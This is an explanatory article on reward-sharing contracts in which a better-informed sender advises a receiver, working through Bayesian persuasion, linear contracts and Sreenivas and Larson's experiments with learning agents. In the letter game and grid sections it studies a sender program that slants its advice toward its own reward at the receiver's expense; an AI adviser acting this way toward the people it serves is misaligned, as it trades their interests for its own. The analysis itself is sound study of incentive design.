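# Reward-sharing contracts between a learning AI sender and a human receiver

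## What is a reward-sharing contract between a sender and a receiver?

A reward-sharing contract is an agreement in which one party gives another a fixed fraction of whatever it earns. Sales commissions and book royalties are examples. In a contract between a sender and a receiver, the sender has better information but can only advise the receiver, who takes the action. Their interests usually overlap only in part, so the sender has some reason to share what it knows and some reason to distort it.

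An online marketplace is an everyday example. The platform can see what shoppers look for across the whole site, while a woman who sells kitchenware there sees little beyond her own orders. But she decides what to stock and what to charge, and the platform can only make suggestions. If it suggests a certain kettle, that may be the product that would earn her the most, or the site may have too few kettles and the platform may want someone to fill the gap, because it wants volume and variety across the market. Under a reward-sharing contract, the platform might receive a tenth of what she earns. Bad advice would then cost the platform a tenth of what she loses, but it may accept that loss to get a fuller catalogue.

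*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) starts from marketplaces of this kind, and its experiments are the most direct evidence of what happens under such a contract. In its model, the receiver pays the sender, who advises it. *Paying and Persuading* (Luo, 2025) instead studies payments from the sender to the receiver, with Uber and its drivers as an example. The sender and receiver in Sreenivas and Larson's experiments are both computer programs that learn by trial and error, and no humans took part.

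### The terms

A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, such as a seller's profit or the value a programmer assigns to each result in a program. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do based on what one observes. The receiver's policy determines which action to take, given the receiver's own view of the situation and any advice. The sender's policy, which economists call a signalling policy, determines what advice to give in each true situation, and it may involve chance. For example, a forecaster might warn of rain before every wet day and before one dry day in five, and anyone who knows this rule can work out how informative a warning is. Commitment means that the sender announces its rule before seeing the case at hand and then keeps to it.

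A contract is linear when the receiver pays the sender the same fraction of the reward, whatever its size. This fraction, called the share and written c, lies between 0 and 1. If an action brings the receiver a reward R and the sender a reward S, then after the transfer the receiver has (1 − c)R and the sender has S + cR. These are their effective rewards. They add up to R + S for every value of c, so the transfer can raise the total only by changing the advice or the action. The sender also shares the receiver's losses, unlike a marketplace that only takes a commission on a seller's revenue. If the receiver loses 1 and c is 0.2, the sender bears 0.2 of the loss.

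### The recommendation letter, without payment

*Algorithmic Information Structure Design* (Dughmi, 2017) distinguishes two ways of influencing a self-interested party, by offering incentives and by shaping beliefs. The standard theory of shaping beliefs is Bayesian persuasion, set out in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In this theory, the sender cannot pay anyone and chooses only what the receiver will find out. The receiver knows the sender's rule for choosing messages, and when a message arrives she revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report its result in full. Although only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, a well-chosen investigation leads a rational judge to convict 60 per cent of all defendants.

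Sreenivas and Larson use Dughmi's version of the story, which is about letters of recommendation. A professor writes letters for his students, and a recruiter decides whom to hire. One student in three is strong, and only the professor knows which. The recruiter gets +1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for hiring nobody. The professor gets +1 for any hire.

If 100 of 300 students are strong, a recruiter without letters hires no one, since hiring everybody would bring her 100 − 200, a loss of 1/3 per student. With honest letters she hires the 100 strong ones, and she and the professor each earn 1/3 per student. The professor can earn more by recommending all the strong students and also a fraction q of the weak ones. A recruiter who follows his letters then gains 100 from the strong and loses 200q on the weak, so following them is at least as good as ignoring them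 as long as q is no more than 1/2. The professor earns 100 + 200q, which grows with q, so he sets q = 1/2. He recommends 100 strong students and 100 weak ones, and the recruiter hires all 200, which gives him 2/3 per student and her 0.

The sender would only hurt himself by withholding a strong student's letter. He would lose that hire, and because the recruiter's margin would shrink by 1, he would also have to stop recommending a weak student.

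| Signalling policy | What the recruiter does | Professor | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letters | Hires nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A letter for every student | Hires nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Letters for strong students only | Hires the strong | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Letters for all the strong and half the weak | Hires everyone with a letter | 2/3 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same sum, so in this game, persuading the recruiter to hire a weak student moves value from the recruiter to the professor without changing the total.

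Lin, Li, Zha and colleagues (2023) write in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the professor needs to "lie" (their quotation marks) to serve his interest best. A letter for a weak student does misdescribe that student, but the recruiter has no false belief about the letters as a whole. She knows that half of them are for weak students, and she follows them because no other option gives her a higher reward. The only constraint on the professor is the obedience condition, which requires that following the advice give the recruiter at least as much reward as ignoring it.

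At q = 1/2 the condition holds with equality, so the recruiter is indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Dughmi instead has the professor recommend just under half of the weak students, which gives the recruiter a slight incentive to comply and the professor just under 2/3. The difference is trivial in theory, but it may matter more to a recruiter who has to estimate the value of the letters from experience, since a short run of bad luck would be enough to make her stop relying on them.

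The result depends on the professor's commitment. If he could decide letter by letter, he would recommend every weak student, because he gets 1 if the student is hired and 0 otherwise. The recruiter would expect this, ignore the letters and hire nobody, leaving both with 0. Promising to recommend only half of the weak students therefore raises the professor's expected payoff from 0 to 2/3. Communication without such a promise is called cheap talk.

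To show that such a promise can be realistic, Kamenica and Gentzkow point to schools that fix a grading policy and to drug trials whose design researchers must register in advance. They also prove that a sender never gains more without commitment than with it, so their results at least give an upper limit on what a sender can gain without commitment. Dughmi adds that whoever runs an automated adviser can publish its source code, and that those who receive the advice can check it over time with statistical tests. These tests require some record of what the right advice would have been, which a receiver who sees little of the situation may not have. Whether the sender keeps its promise is not an issue in Sreenivas and Larson's experiments, because the program draws its advice with exactly the announced probability.

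They also simplify the signalling policy to a single number, the commitment probability p. With probability p the advice is the action best for the receiver, and otherwise it is the action best for the sender. In the letter game, the first kind of advice is "hire the strong ones" and the second is "hire everybody". A recruiter who obeys gets 1/3 per student from the first and −1/3 from the second, an average of p/3 − (1 − p)/3, which is zero at p = 1/2. The professor gets 1/3 from the first and 1 from the second, an average of 2/3 at p = 1/2. Setting p = 1/2 gives the policy of the last row again. Strong students always get a letter because both kinds of advice favour them, and weak students get one half of the time. The advice is therefore what the recruiter would have wanted for two students in three, even though p is only 1/2.

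To give either kind of advice under this simplification, the sender must see the whole situation, know the receiver's rewards and be able to compute the best action for each side. Sreenivas and Larson concede that this is a strong assumption, and defend it partly by arguing that a large platform can use its long dealings with sellers to infer what they want. A single p also rules out subtler policies, such as slanting the advice only where the sender gains much and the receiver loses little. The sender loses nothing from this restriction in the letter game, but in a richer setting it might do better with a free choice of policy than with the best p.

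### The order of moves

With the contract added, the sender has two things to announce, its p and its price. The parties meet repeatedly, in episodes. In the letter game an episode is a run of 50 students. In the other environment that Sreenivas and Larson built, the receiver moves about a ten-by-ten grid on which it can collect apples and diamonds, and it sees only the cells near it while the sender sees them all. A single episode goes like this:

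1. The sender offers a pair ⟨p, c⟩, that is, a commitment probability and the share of the receiver's reward that it wants in return.
2. The receiver accepts or rejects the offer for the whole episode, with no bargaining. If it rejects, it pays nothing, gets no advice and acts on its own observations.
3. At each step the receiver observes what it can. If it has accepted, the sender also gives it advice, which is best for the receiver with probability p and best for the sender otherwise.
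4. The receiver acts. It is free to ignore the advice.
5. Both parties collect their rewards from that action, and under an accepted contract the share c of the receiver's reward passes to the sender.
6. When the episode ends, the sender updates its estimate of what this offer earns, and the receiver updates its estimate of what accepting or rejecting it earns.

Accepting the contract does not oblige the receiver to follow the sender's advice, but a receiver that accepts and then ignores the advice still owes the sender the agreed share of its reward. The receiver cannot default, because Sreenivas and Larson, like most of the literature, assume that contracts are enforced. The sender understands the environment from the start and only has to learn which offers increase its own reward, while the receiver has to learn both whether to accept the contract and whether to follow the advice. The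 contract's benefit depends on the setting, and it is small in the letter game because the professor's best policy already leaves the recruiter with almost no reward to share.

### Why a fixed fraction

The payment could depend on the receiver's reward in many ways. The case for a flat percentage, which looks like the crudest option, comes from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies pay for performance. Its standard model has a principal, who owns the proceeds, and an agent, who does the work. The principal can see results but not effort, so she ties the agent's pay to results, as a company does when it pays a salesperson on commission.

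If the principal knows everything else about the situation, she can compute the contract that earns her most, but that contract can be very odd. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example with six possible outcomes, worth between 1 and 5.2 to the principal. Her best contract pays the agent about 3.93 when the outcome is worth 5, about 2.04 when it is worth 5.1 and nothing when it is worth 5.2, so the agent could earn more by making a good result slightly worse. Under a linear contract, the agent's pay always rises with the value of the outcome.

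However, a linear contract can leave the principal with less than another contract would. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the agent can do nothing, work moderately (at a cost to himself of 1, for expected proceeds of 4) or work hard (at a cost of 2, for expected proceeds of 6). A linear contract must give him half the proceeds to get him to work hard, which leaves the principal an expected 3. A contract that pays him 3 only if the best outcome occurs also gets him to work hard, but its expected payment is 2.5, which leaves her 3.5.

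But that second contract relies on her knowing everything the agent might do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) supposes that she knows only some of his options and judges each contract by its worst possible result. The best contract is then linear. In the example, a half share lets the agent secure 1 by working hard, so anything else he chooses must bring him at least 1. His half of the proceeds is therefore at least 1, and so is hers. The second contract guarantees her less. Under it, hard work brings the agent only 1/2 after his costs, and he would do equally well with a costless action that produced the best outcome (worth 7) one time in six and nothing otherwise. If he chose that action, she would be left with 2/3 on average.

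Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen reach the same conclusion under a different assumption, that the principal knows the cost and average proceeds of every action but not how the proceeds are distributed around that average. They also show that the best linear contract does much worse than the best contract of any kind only when the agent has many actions and both the costs and the average proceeds differ enormously from one action to another.

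For programs that learn, another argument may matter more. The 2026 introduction reports a result of Zhu and colleagues (2023) on a principal who has to find a good contract by trial and error. With a million rounds and ten possible outcomes, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a principal who uses only linear contracts can keep her total shortfall to about 10,000 relative to the best linear contract. A principal who considers contracts of every form cannot guarantee a shortfall below about 316,000 relative to the best contract of any form. The shortfall is smaller with linear contracts because a principal who offers slightly too large a share loses only the excess.

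None of these theorems applies directly to an adviser who charges for advice. In all of them, the party that owns the proceeds writes the contract, knows less than the other party and pays for effort the other party would rather not make. In Sreenivas and Larson's model, the better-informed party writes the contract and collects the money, and giving honest advice takes no effort, though it means giving up the chance to steer the receiver. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen warn against conflating contract theory with signalling, because in signalling the better-informed party does the designing. Sreenivas and Larson cite the robustness results as their reason for using linear contracts. Those results make linear contracts reasonable to try, but do not establish that a fixed share is the best arrangement for a sender, let alone for a receiver. Linear contracts do keep their practical advantage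 when the roles change, since with six possible values each for p and c, the sender in the grid has only 36 offers to try.

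## How does a share of the reward change what each side wants?

Under an accepted contract, the receiver's effective reward is (1 − c)R and the sender's is S + cR. The receiver's reward is smaller but still depends only on R. The sender's reward now includes cR, and if cR is large enough, the sender will want to give different advice.

### The receiver

Suppose one action earns the receiver 5 and another earns it 3. If the receiver gives away a share c = 0.8, it keeps 1 from the first and 0.6 from the second, so it still prefers the first. As long as c is below 1, (1 − c)R ranks actions in the same order as R. The same is true of policies with uncertain outcomes, because scaling every reward scales the average by the same factor. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives a one-line proof. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*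 (2024), which is about inferring rewards from behaviour, also notes that multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policies are best. An observer therefore could not tell from an ideal receiver's behaviour whether it keeps all of its reward or a tenth of it.

The same reasoning applies to advice. Under a contract, the receiver keeps (1 − c) of what it earns whether it follows the advice or ignores it, so the share does not affect the obedience condition. The share does affect the receiver's earlier decision whether to accept the contract, because a receiver that rejects the contract keeps everything it earns on its own.

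At c = 1 the receiver gets 0 whatever it does, so it is indifferent between all its actions and has no reason to follow good advice or avoid bad advice. Sreenivas and Larson allow their sender to ask for this share.

The size of the reward can affect how well a program learns, even when it does not change the best policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained PPO, the learning algorithm that Sreenivas and Larson use for the receiver's moves, to adjust the settings of a search procedure. With unscaled rewards, PPO improved for the first 40,000 steps and then stagnated without finding a good policy. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) found that rescaling rewards helped a simpler learner when it updated its estimate of future reward 1 or 10 times per round, but had no significant effect at 100 updates. That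 paper attributes the benefit to shrinking rewards that were too large. A contract also shrinks rewards, so a high c might help or hinder the receiver's learning, but Sreenivas and Larson report no test of this.

A cost that the receiver bears alone is a more serious exception. Suppose the kitchenware seller can do nothing, make a moderate effort (cost 1, expected proceeds 4) or work hard (cost 2, expected proceeds 6), as in the example by Dütting and colleagues. If the platform takes a share c of the proceeds, her payoff is (1 − c) times the proceeds, minus the full cost of her effort.

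| Share c | Do nothing | Moderate effort | Hard work | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Hard work |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Hard work |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Moderate effort |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | Nothing |

Her choice changes at c = 0.5 and again at c = 0.75. If the platform took its share of the proceeds after subtracting the cost of her effort, she would work hard at any share below 1, but the platform would have to know how much she values an evening of her time. Sreenivas and Larson's receiver has no private costs. R includes everything the receiver cares about, and the sender's share applies to all of R.

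### The sender

In their grid, the receiver gets 1 for an apple and nothing for a diamond, so its reward vector is ⟨1, 0⟩, an arrow pointing along the apple axis. The sender's vector is ⟨cos θ, sin θ⟩, an arrow of the same length at an angle θ to the receiver's. A sender at 60° gets 0.5 when the receiver picks up an apple and about 0.87 for a diamond.

Under a contract, the sender also gets c for every apple, so its vector becomes ⟨cos θ + c, sin θ⟩. At 60° and c = 0.8 an apple is worth 1.3 to it and a diamond still 0.87. It used to prefer diamonds and now prefers apples. The angle between its new vector and the receiver's is the one whose tangent is 0.87/1.3, or about 34°. The same calculation gives the other angles:

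| Original angle θ | c = 0.4 | c = 0.8 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 22° | 17° | 15° |
| 45° | 33° | 25° | 22.5° |
| 60° | 44° | 34° | 30° |
| 90° | 68° | 51° | 45° |
| 180° | 180° | 180° | indifferent |

At c = 1 the angle is half its original size, because the sum of two arrows of equal length points midway between them. Even a sender that takes the receiver's whole reward therefore still values diamonds.

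The 180° row is different because that sender loses 1 for every apple and doesn't care about diamonds. At c = 0.8 it still loses 0.2 per apple, so it would prefer the receiver to collect none, though it cares less. At c = 1 its loss and its share cancel, and it is indifferent to what the receiver does. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study how a firm should pay an expert for a recommendation. They conclude that a firm consulting several experts should not let them "short-sell" shares in its project, since they would then profit if the project went badly. A sender at 180° starts out in that position, and a contract with c below 1 weakens its incentive to see the receiver do badly but doesn't remove it.

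At c = 1 the sender's effective reward is S + R, so it wants whatever is best for the two together. But the receiver then keeps none of its reward, so it no longer cares what happens. This is a drawback of transferring reward in only one direction. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) considers an exchange in which every player keeps a fraction of its own reward and divides the rest among the others. If two players each keep half, each ends up with half of the total, so both want the total to be as large as possible.

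The angle between the two sides' rewards only partly measures their conflict. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the angle between a true reward and a substitute for it, and its guarantee counts progress on the substitute only in proportion to cos θ. By that measure, a share of 0.8 raises the alignment of a sender at 60° from 0.5 to 0.83. But cos θ is a pessimistic factor, as the paper acknowledges. If the nearest apple and the nearest diamond lie in the same direction, even a sender at 90° will send the receiver the right way for a while. Measuring how much the two sides disagree requires comparing what each earns under the other's favourite policy.

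### The least honest advice worth following

Sreenivas and Larson's analysis is based on four averages. Each is the average reward that one party earns over an episode if the receiver follows one of two policies throughout. The first letter after the V shows whose reward it is, and the second shows whose best policy the receiver follows. The values in brackets are for the letter game, per student.

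| | Receiver's best policy | Sender's best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's reward | V_RR (1/3) | V_RS (−1/3) |
| Sender's reward | V_SR (1/3) | V_SS (1) |

The sender's best policy here is the one that maximises S alone, before any transfer.

With commitment probability p, an obedient receiver earns pV_RR + (1 − p)V_RS before the transfer. If U₀ is its outside option, following the advice is worthwhile when

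pV_RR + (1 − p)V_RS ≥ U₀,

which rearranges to

p ≥ p_min = (U₀ − V_RS) / (V_RR − V_RS).

A negative result means that even wholly self-interested advice is better than none, and p_min is then 0. In the letter game, where U₀ is 0, the formula gives the familiar 1/2. Without a contract the sender earns pV_SR + (1 − p)V_SS. This never rises with p, since V_SS is by definition at least as large as V_SR, so the sender chooses p_min. (The appendix of the paper exchanges the minimum and the maximum in the rule that keeps p between 0 and 1, which would make p equal to 1 in every case. The main text has the rule right.)

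In the grid, the receiver's outside option depends on how far it can see. With low visibility, it averages −20.81 per episode on its own and −6.26 with free advice from a sender at 90°, which cares only about diamonds. This advice is bad for collecting apples but still better than acting alone, so p_min is 0. With high visibility, the receiver averages 11.69 alone, and p_min for the same sender is roughly a third.

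The formula for p_min assumes that a receiver either follows all the advice or ignores all of it. But a receiver that can see an apple beside it may take the apple and follow the advice at other times. Such a receiver has a better alternative than U₀, so the sender may have to offer more than p_min to get it to follow all the advice.

The formula also assumes that mixing two policies earns the weighted average of what each earns. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for a mixture over whole trajectories, as when a sender tosses a coin once and gives the same kind of advice for the whole episode. It also holds exactly in the letter game, where each student is a separate decision. But in the grid, Sreenivas and Larson's sender draws again at every step. Suppose an apple lies three steps to the left of the receiver and a diamond three steps to the right. Either policy alone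 would reach an object in three steps, but a receiver that follows a new coin toss at each step goes back and forth and needs nine on average. Intermediate values of p can therefore earn both sides less than the formula gives, although it is still correct at p = 0 and p = 1.

### The share that makes honest advice pay

With a contract, the sender's expected reward is

p(V_SR + cV_RR) + (1 − p)(V_SS + cV_RS).

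If it moves from p = 0 to p = 1, it gives up V_SS − V_SR of its own reward, and it gains c(V_RR − V_RS) through its share of the receiver's. The gain exceeds the loss when c is above

ĉ = (V_SS − V_SR) / (V_RR − V_RS).

The threshold share is the sender's loss from honest advice divided by the receiver's gain. If honesty lowers the sender's reward by 2 and raises the receiver's by 5, the sender needs a share of at least 0.4 to make up the loss.

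Because the sender's reward changes with p at a constant rate, its best choice is always at one end of the range. It chooses p_min when its share is below ĉ and 1 when its share is above ĉ, and it is indifferent when its share equals ĉ. Raising the share from 0 to just under ĉ therefore transfers more of the receiver's reward to the sender without improving the advice.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any positive share gives their expert a strict reason to recommend the best action, because he has no stake in the decision apart from his pay (V_SS and V_SR are equal, so ĉ is 0). If his pay instead depended only on the accuracy of his predictions, he would recommend a bad action with a certain outcome over the best action with an uncertain one, because he could predict the bad action's result perfectly. Sreenivas and Larson's sender, by contrast, needs more than a token share because it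 has something to lose by being honest.

Willis and colleagues calculate a closely related threshold for social dilemmas, in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all would be better off if nobody did. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and gives the other player 3 by cooperating. A player does better by cooperating when each keeps less than 3/4 of its own reward and passes on the rest. At 3/4, the two choices are equally good, because defecting brings a player 3/4 of 1 and cooperating brings it 1/4 of 3. The other player's reward then counts for a third as much as the player's own, which is also the ratio of what cooperating sacrifices to what it gives the other player. Like ĉ, their threshold does not change if all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number.

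A share cannot exceed 1, so a contract can make the sender honest only if ĉ is below 1. Sreenivas and Larson do not say when that is, but it follows from their formula. As long as V_RR is greater than V_RS, ĉ is below 1 exactly when

V_SS − V_SR < V_RR − V_RS,

and moving one term from each side to the other gives

V_SS + V_RS < V_SR + V_RR.

The left side is the total welfare from the sender's best policy, and the right side is the total from the receiver's best policy. Therefore ĉ is below 1 exactly when the receiver's best policy produces the larger total. This also follows without algebra, because a larger share can only make the receiver's policy more attractive to the sender, and at c = 1 the sender ranks the two policies by their totals. If the sender does not prefer the receiver's policy at c = 1, it would not prefer it at any smaller share.

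The transfer cancels out of the two parties' total, as *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) also proves for a principal who pays several agents under linear contracts. A contract can therefore move the sender to honest advice if that produces a larger total than the sender's own policy, but no share will make the sender prefer honesty if its own policy produces more.

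### The letter game with a contract

In the letter game, the professor gives up 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 by being honest and the recruiter gains 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, so ĉ = 1. The two policies also have the same total reward, 2/3.

When the recruiter hires a weak student, the professor gains 1 and she loses 1. If he takes a share c of her reward, he also bears c of her loss, so his net gain is 1 − c. At c = 0.8 he still gains 0.2 from each weak student she hires, so he still recommends half of them. That leaves her with nothing to share, so he gets 2/3 at every c below 1, the same as without a contract.

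This depends on her loss from a weak student being exactly equal to his gain. With a different loss, the game turns out differently:

| Recruiter's loss per weak hire | Total, honest letters | Total, hire everyone | ĉ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, without a contract, the recruiter will tolerate letters for only a quarter of the weak students, and the professor earns 1/2 while she earns 0. If they agree on c = 0.6, his best option is to write honest letters. He then gets 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/3, or about 0.53, and she keeps about 0.13, so both gain. The professor would prefer an even higher share, since he gives the same advice at any share above 0.5. In the first row, hiring a weak student benefits the professor more than it harms the recruiter, so no share will stop him from recommending weak students.

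### A rough threshold for the grid

Sreenivas and Larson give no values of ĉ for the grid, but one can estimate them from their free-advice results at low visibility. Their sender usually chose p = 0 in that setting, so what the receiver collected is an approximation to the sender's best policy. At θ = 0° the two sides want the same thing, and the receiver collected 74.8 apples and 3.9 diamonds per episode, which approximates the receiver's best policy. The difference between the two gives the number of apples lost and diamonds gained when the receiver is led by the sender's interests, and the threshold is then

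ĉ ≈ sin θ × (diamonds gained / apples lost) − cos θ.

Another way is to use the rewards that Sreenivas and Larson report. These are 20 to 21 below the value of the objects collected, for both sides and at every angle, and the paper does not explain the gap. If the gap were constant, it would cancel out of ĉ. It varies slightly, so the two methods disagree a little. (For the second, V_SR is the value to the sender of the objects collected at 0°, less the same 21.)

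| θ | Apples lost | Diamonds gained | ĉ from objects | ĉ from rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 9.2 | 23.8 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 45° | 21.5 | 41.3 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 60° | 43.5 | 58.5 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 90° | 60.2 | 64.6 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

ĉ is about 0.5 at 30°, about 0.7 at 45° and 60°, and slightly above 1 at 90°. The 30° figure is the least certain because its denominator is a small number of apples.

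At 90° the exact value is probably 1. Apples and diamonds appear in the grid in the same way, so the best policy for a sender that wants only diamonds should gain as many diamonds as it loses apples, compared with the best policy for a receiver that wants only apples. The sender's best policy should also yield only about 4 apples per episode, but the receiver collected 14.6, which suggests that the receiver did not always follow the advice. At 180° the first formula gives exactly 1 whatever the counts, because each apple gives the receiver as much reward as it takes from the sender.

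Sreenivas and Larson's sender chooses its share in steps of 0.2. If these estimates are about right, the lowest share that makes honest advice its best choice is 0.6 at 30° and 0.8 at 45° and 60°. At 90° and 180°, no share below 1 does this.

### Only two policies to choose from

The contract changes what the sender wants the receiver to do, but the sender can't recommend that new preference. It can recommend only the receiver's best policy, the policy that was best for the sender before any transfer, or a random mixture of the two. At 60° and c = 0.8, the sender's interests point at 34°, and neither policy is designed for that angle. The sender never recommends the policy that is best for the sum of the two rewards, unless that policy happens to be one of the two it can recommend.

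The free-advice results indicate how much reward is lost as a result. The receiver collected 98 objects per episode when advised by a 45° sender, which values apples and diamonds equally. It collected 79 under its own best policy and 83 when advised by the 90° sender. With a sender at 90°, apples and diamonds count equally towards the total, so the 45° sender's policy would beat both of the available ones by about a fifth. The same is true at 60°, though the gap is smaller. At the values objects have for that sender when c is 0.8, the receiver's best policy is worth about 101 to the sender and the sender's original policy about 95, but a 30° sender's policy would be worth 109.

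*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that as the weights on two goals shift, different policies can become best in turn, each over its own range of weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes the set of all policies that are best for some weighting, which can be infinite. A sender free to choose any policy could move through a series of them as c rises, but Sreenivas and Larson's sender switches policy only once, at ĉ.

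The restriction can also help the receiver. Suppose that, of 300 students, 100 are strong, 100 are mediocre and 100 are hopeless. The recruiter loses 1.25 by hiring a mediocre student and 2 by hiring a hopeless one, while the professor gains 1 from either hire. A professor who could treat the two groups differently would stop wanting hopeless students hired once his share passed 0.5, and mediocre ones once it passed 0.8. A professor who has to choose a single p for both groups switches to honest letters for everybody at about 0.62. Between 0.62 and 0.8, the recruiter gets honest letters from the restricted professor, while the less restricted one would recommend enough mediocre students that she gained nothing from his advice.

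Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, call reducing a game to a choice between fixed policies empirical game-theoretic analysis. They also give an example where a less restricted choice produces two thresholds. Players can contribute to a public fund that multiplies each contribution by a larger factor up to a set amount and by a smaller factor beyond it. Once players share enough of their rewards, it becomes worthwhile to contribute up to that amount. They have to share more before it becomes worthwhile to contribute everything.

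Willis and colleagues trained programs to pursue their own rewards, then raised the fraction that each shared with the others in stages, continuing the training at every stage so the policies could adapt. In one game with seven players, the average total reward was 295 when each player kept 33 per cent of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29 per cent, and sharing more brought no further improvement. A small change in the share can therefore have a large effect even when players are able to learn intermediate policies, which suggests that the jump at ĉ does not necessarily result from having only two policies. The value of ĉ is less certain, because it comes from comparing the receiver's best policy with one that might no longer be the sender's best after the transfer.

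## When does a receiver accept a proposal?

Suppose a seller earns $1,000 a month on her own and would earn $1,500 with a platform's advice. If the platform asks for 20 per cent of her earnings, she keeps $1,200 and should accept. If it asks for 40 per cent, she keeps $900 and should refuse, even though the advice is good.

Now suppose she has already agreed to pay 40 per cent. She keeps $900 if she follows the advice and $600 if she ignores it, so she should follow it. The percentage she pays affects whether she should accept the contract, but not whether she should follow the advice once she has accepted.

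Let A be the receiver's average reward per episode with advice, before the transfer, and let U₀ be its outside option. Accepting is worthwhile when

(1 − c)A ≥ U₀,

which is the participation condition. Once it has accepted a contract with c below 1, following the advice is worthwhile when A ≥ U₀, as with free advice.

Persuasion theory usually has a stricter obedience condition than Sreenivas and Larson's. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) requires that, for each recommendation, the receiver prefer following it to taking any other action. Sreenivas and Larson's condition compares a whole episode of following advice with a whole episode without it, so it is a participation condition for free advice.

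Participation needs little attention in much of contract theory. In the standard model that Dütting and colleagues describe, the agent can always do nothing at no cost, and the principal can never make him pay, so accepting a contract can't leave him with less than zero. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) makes the same point about an expert paid to gather information, who can accept, gather nothing and lose nothing. But a receiver that earns a positive reward on its own can lose by accepting, because if the advice is useless, it is worse off by cU₀.

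### The highest acceptable share

When U₀ is positive, the participation condition rearranges to

c ≤ 1 − U₀/A = (A − U₀)/A.

The largest share of earnings a receiver should pay is the gain from the advice divided by total earnings with the advice. The seller earns $1,500 with the advice, $500 more than without it, so she should pay at most a third of her earnings.

When U₀ is negative, the receiver should accept any share. It could even accept the contract and ignore the advice, since the sender would bear part of the receiver's losses.

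Sreenivas and Larson's formal analysis misses this dependence on the price. To simplify their formulas, they subtract U₀ from the receiver's rewards, so that its outside option becomes zero. The condition for accepting then becomes

(1 − c)(A − U₀) ≥ 0.

This condition determines whether a receiver follows advice under a contract it has already accepted. If it also determined acceptance, a receiver that gains from the advice should accept any c below 1, because the factor (1 − c) would make no difference. For the seller, the formula gives a benefit of $300 at a share of 40 per cent, but she would actually lose $100, because the formula leaves out the $400 she pays on the $1,000 she would have earned anyway.

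The same subtraction is harmless when the price is a sum of money, because subtracting a constant from the buyer's payoffs with and without the information doesn't change how much the buyer would pay. *Screening Frontiers* (2026), which analyses the sale of information, defines the information's value as the buyer's payoff with it minus the payoff without it, and sets the payoff without it to zero. The subtraction would also be harmless if the sender took a share only of the receiver's gain from the advice, but the parties would then have to agree on what the receiver would have earned alone.

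In the letter game, the recruiter earns 0 without letters, so the two conditions are the same. In the grid they are different.

### The limit in the grid

The highest acceptable share follows from the rewards that Sreenivas and Larson report, though they don't calculate it. They tested two kinds of receiver. Without advice, the simpler one heads for the nearest apple it can see, or moves at random if it sees none. The other uses breadth-first search, a standard way to find the shortest route, and explores more systematically when no apple is in view.

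All advice is honest at θ = 0°, so A for honest advice is the receiver's reward at that angle when advice is free. The last column shows the average reward the receiver kept at 0° when the sender could charge for advice.

| Receiver | Alone | With honest advice | Highest acceptable share | Kept with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search, good visibility | 11.69 | 53.67 | 0.78 | 20.13 |
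| Simple search, poor visibility | −20.81 | 53.72 | Any | 6.31 |
| Better search, good visibility | 22.33 | 48.94 | 0.54 | 28.51 |
| Better search, poor visibility | −11.09 | 48.46 | Any | 24.91 |

In the first row, the limit on the sender's share is 1 − 11.69/53.67, or 0.78. Shares move in steps of 0.2, so the most the sender can take is 0.6, which leaves the receiver 21.5. At 0.8 the receiver would keep 10.7, about 1 less than it earns alone. When interests were reasonably well aligned, the sender learned to take a 0.6 share in exchange for honest advice.

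With poor visibility, the simple receiver should accept any share, even 1, since 0 is better than −20.81, and the sender learned to take 0.8 or more at angles below 90°. The sender has a reason to stop at 0.8, because at a share of 1 the receiver would have no reason to follow the advice.

With good visibility, better search lowers the limit to 0.54, so the highest share the sender can take is 0.4. Sreenivas and Larson don't report which contracts the sender offered this receiver, but the receiver kept 28.51, close to the 29.4 that a share of 0.4 would leave. Its limit is lower than the simple receiver's mostly because its outside option is better. If it had earned 53.67 with advice, as the simple receiver did, its limit would have been only slightly higher, at 0.58. This agrees with Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2018). *The Design and Price of Information* finds that a buyer's willingness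 to pay for data depends on the quality of the information he already has.

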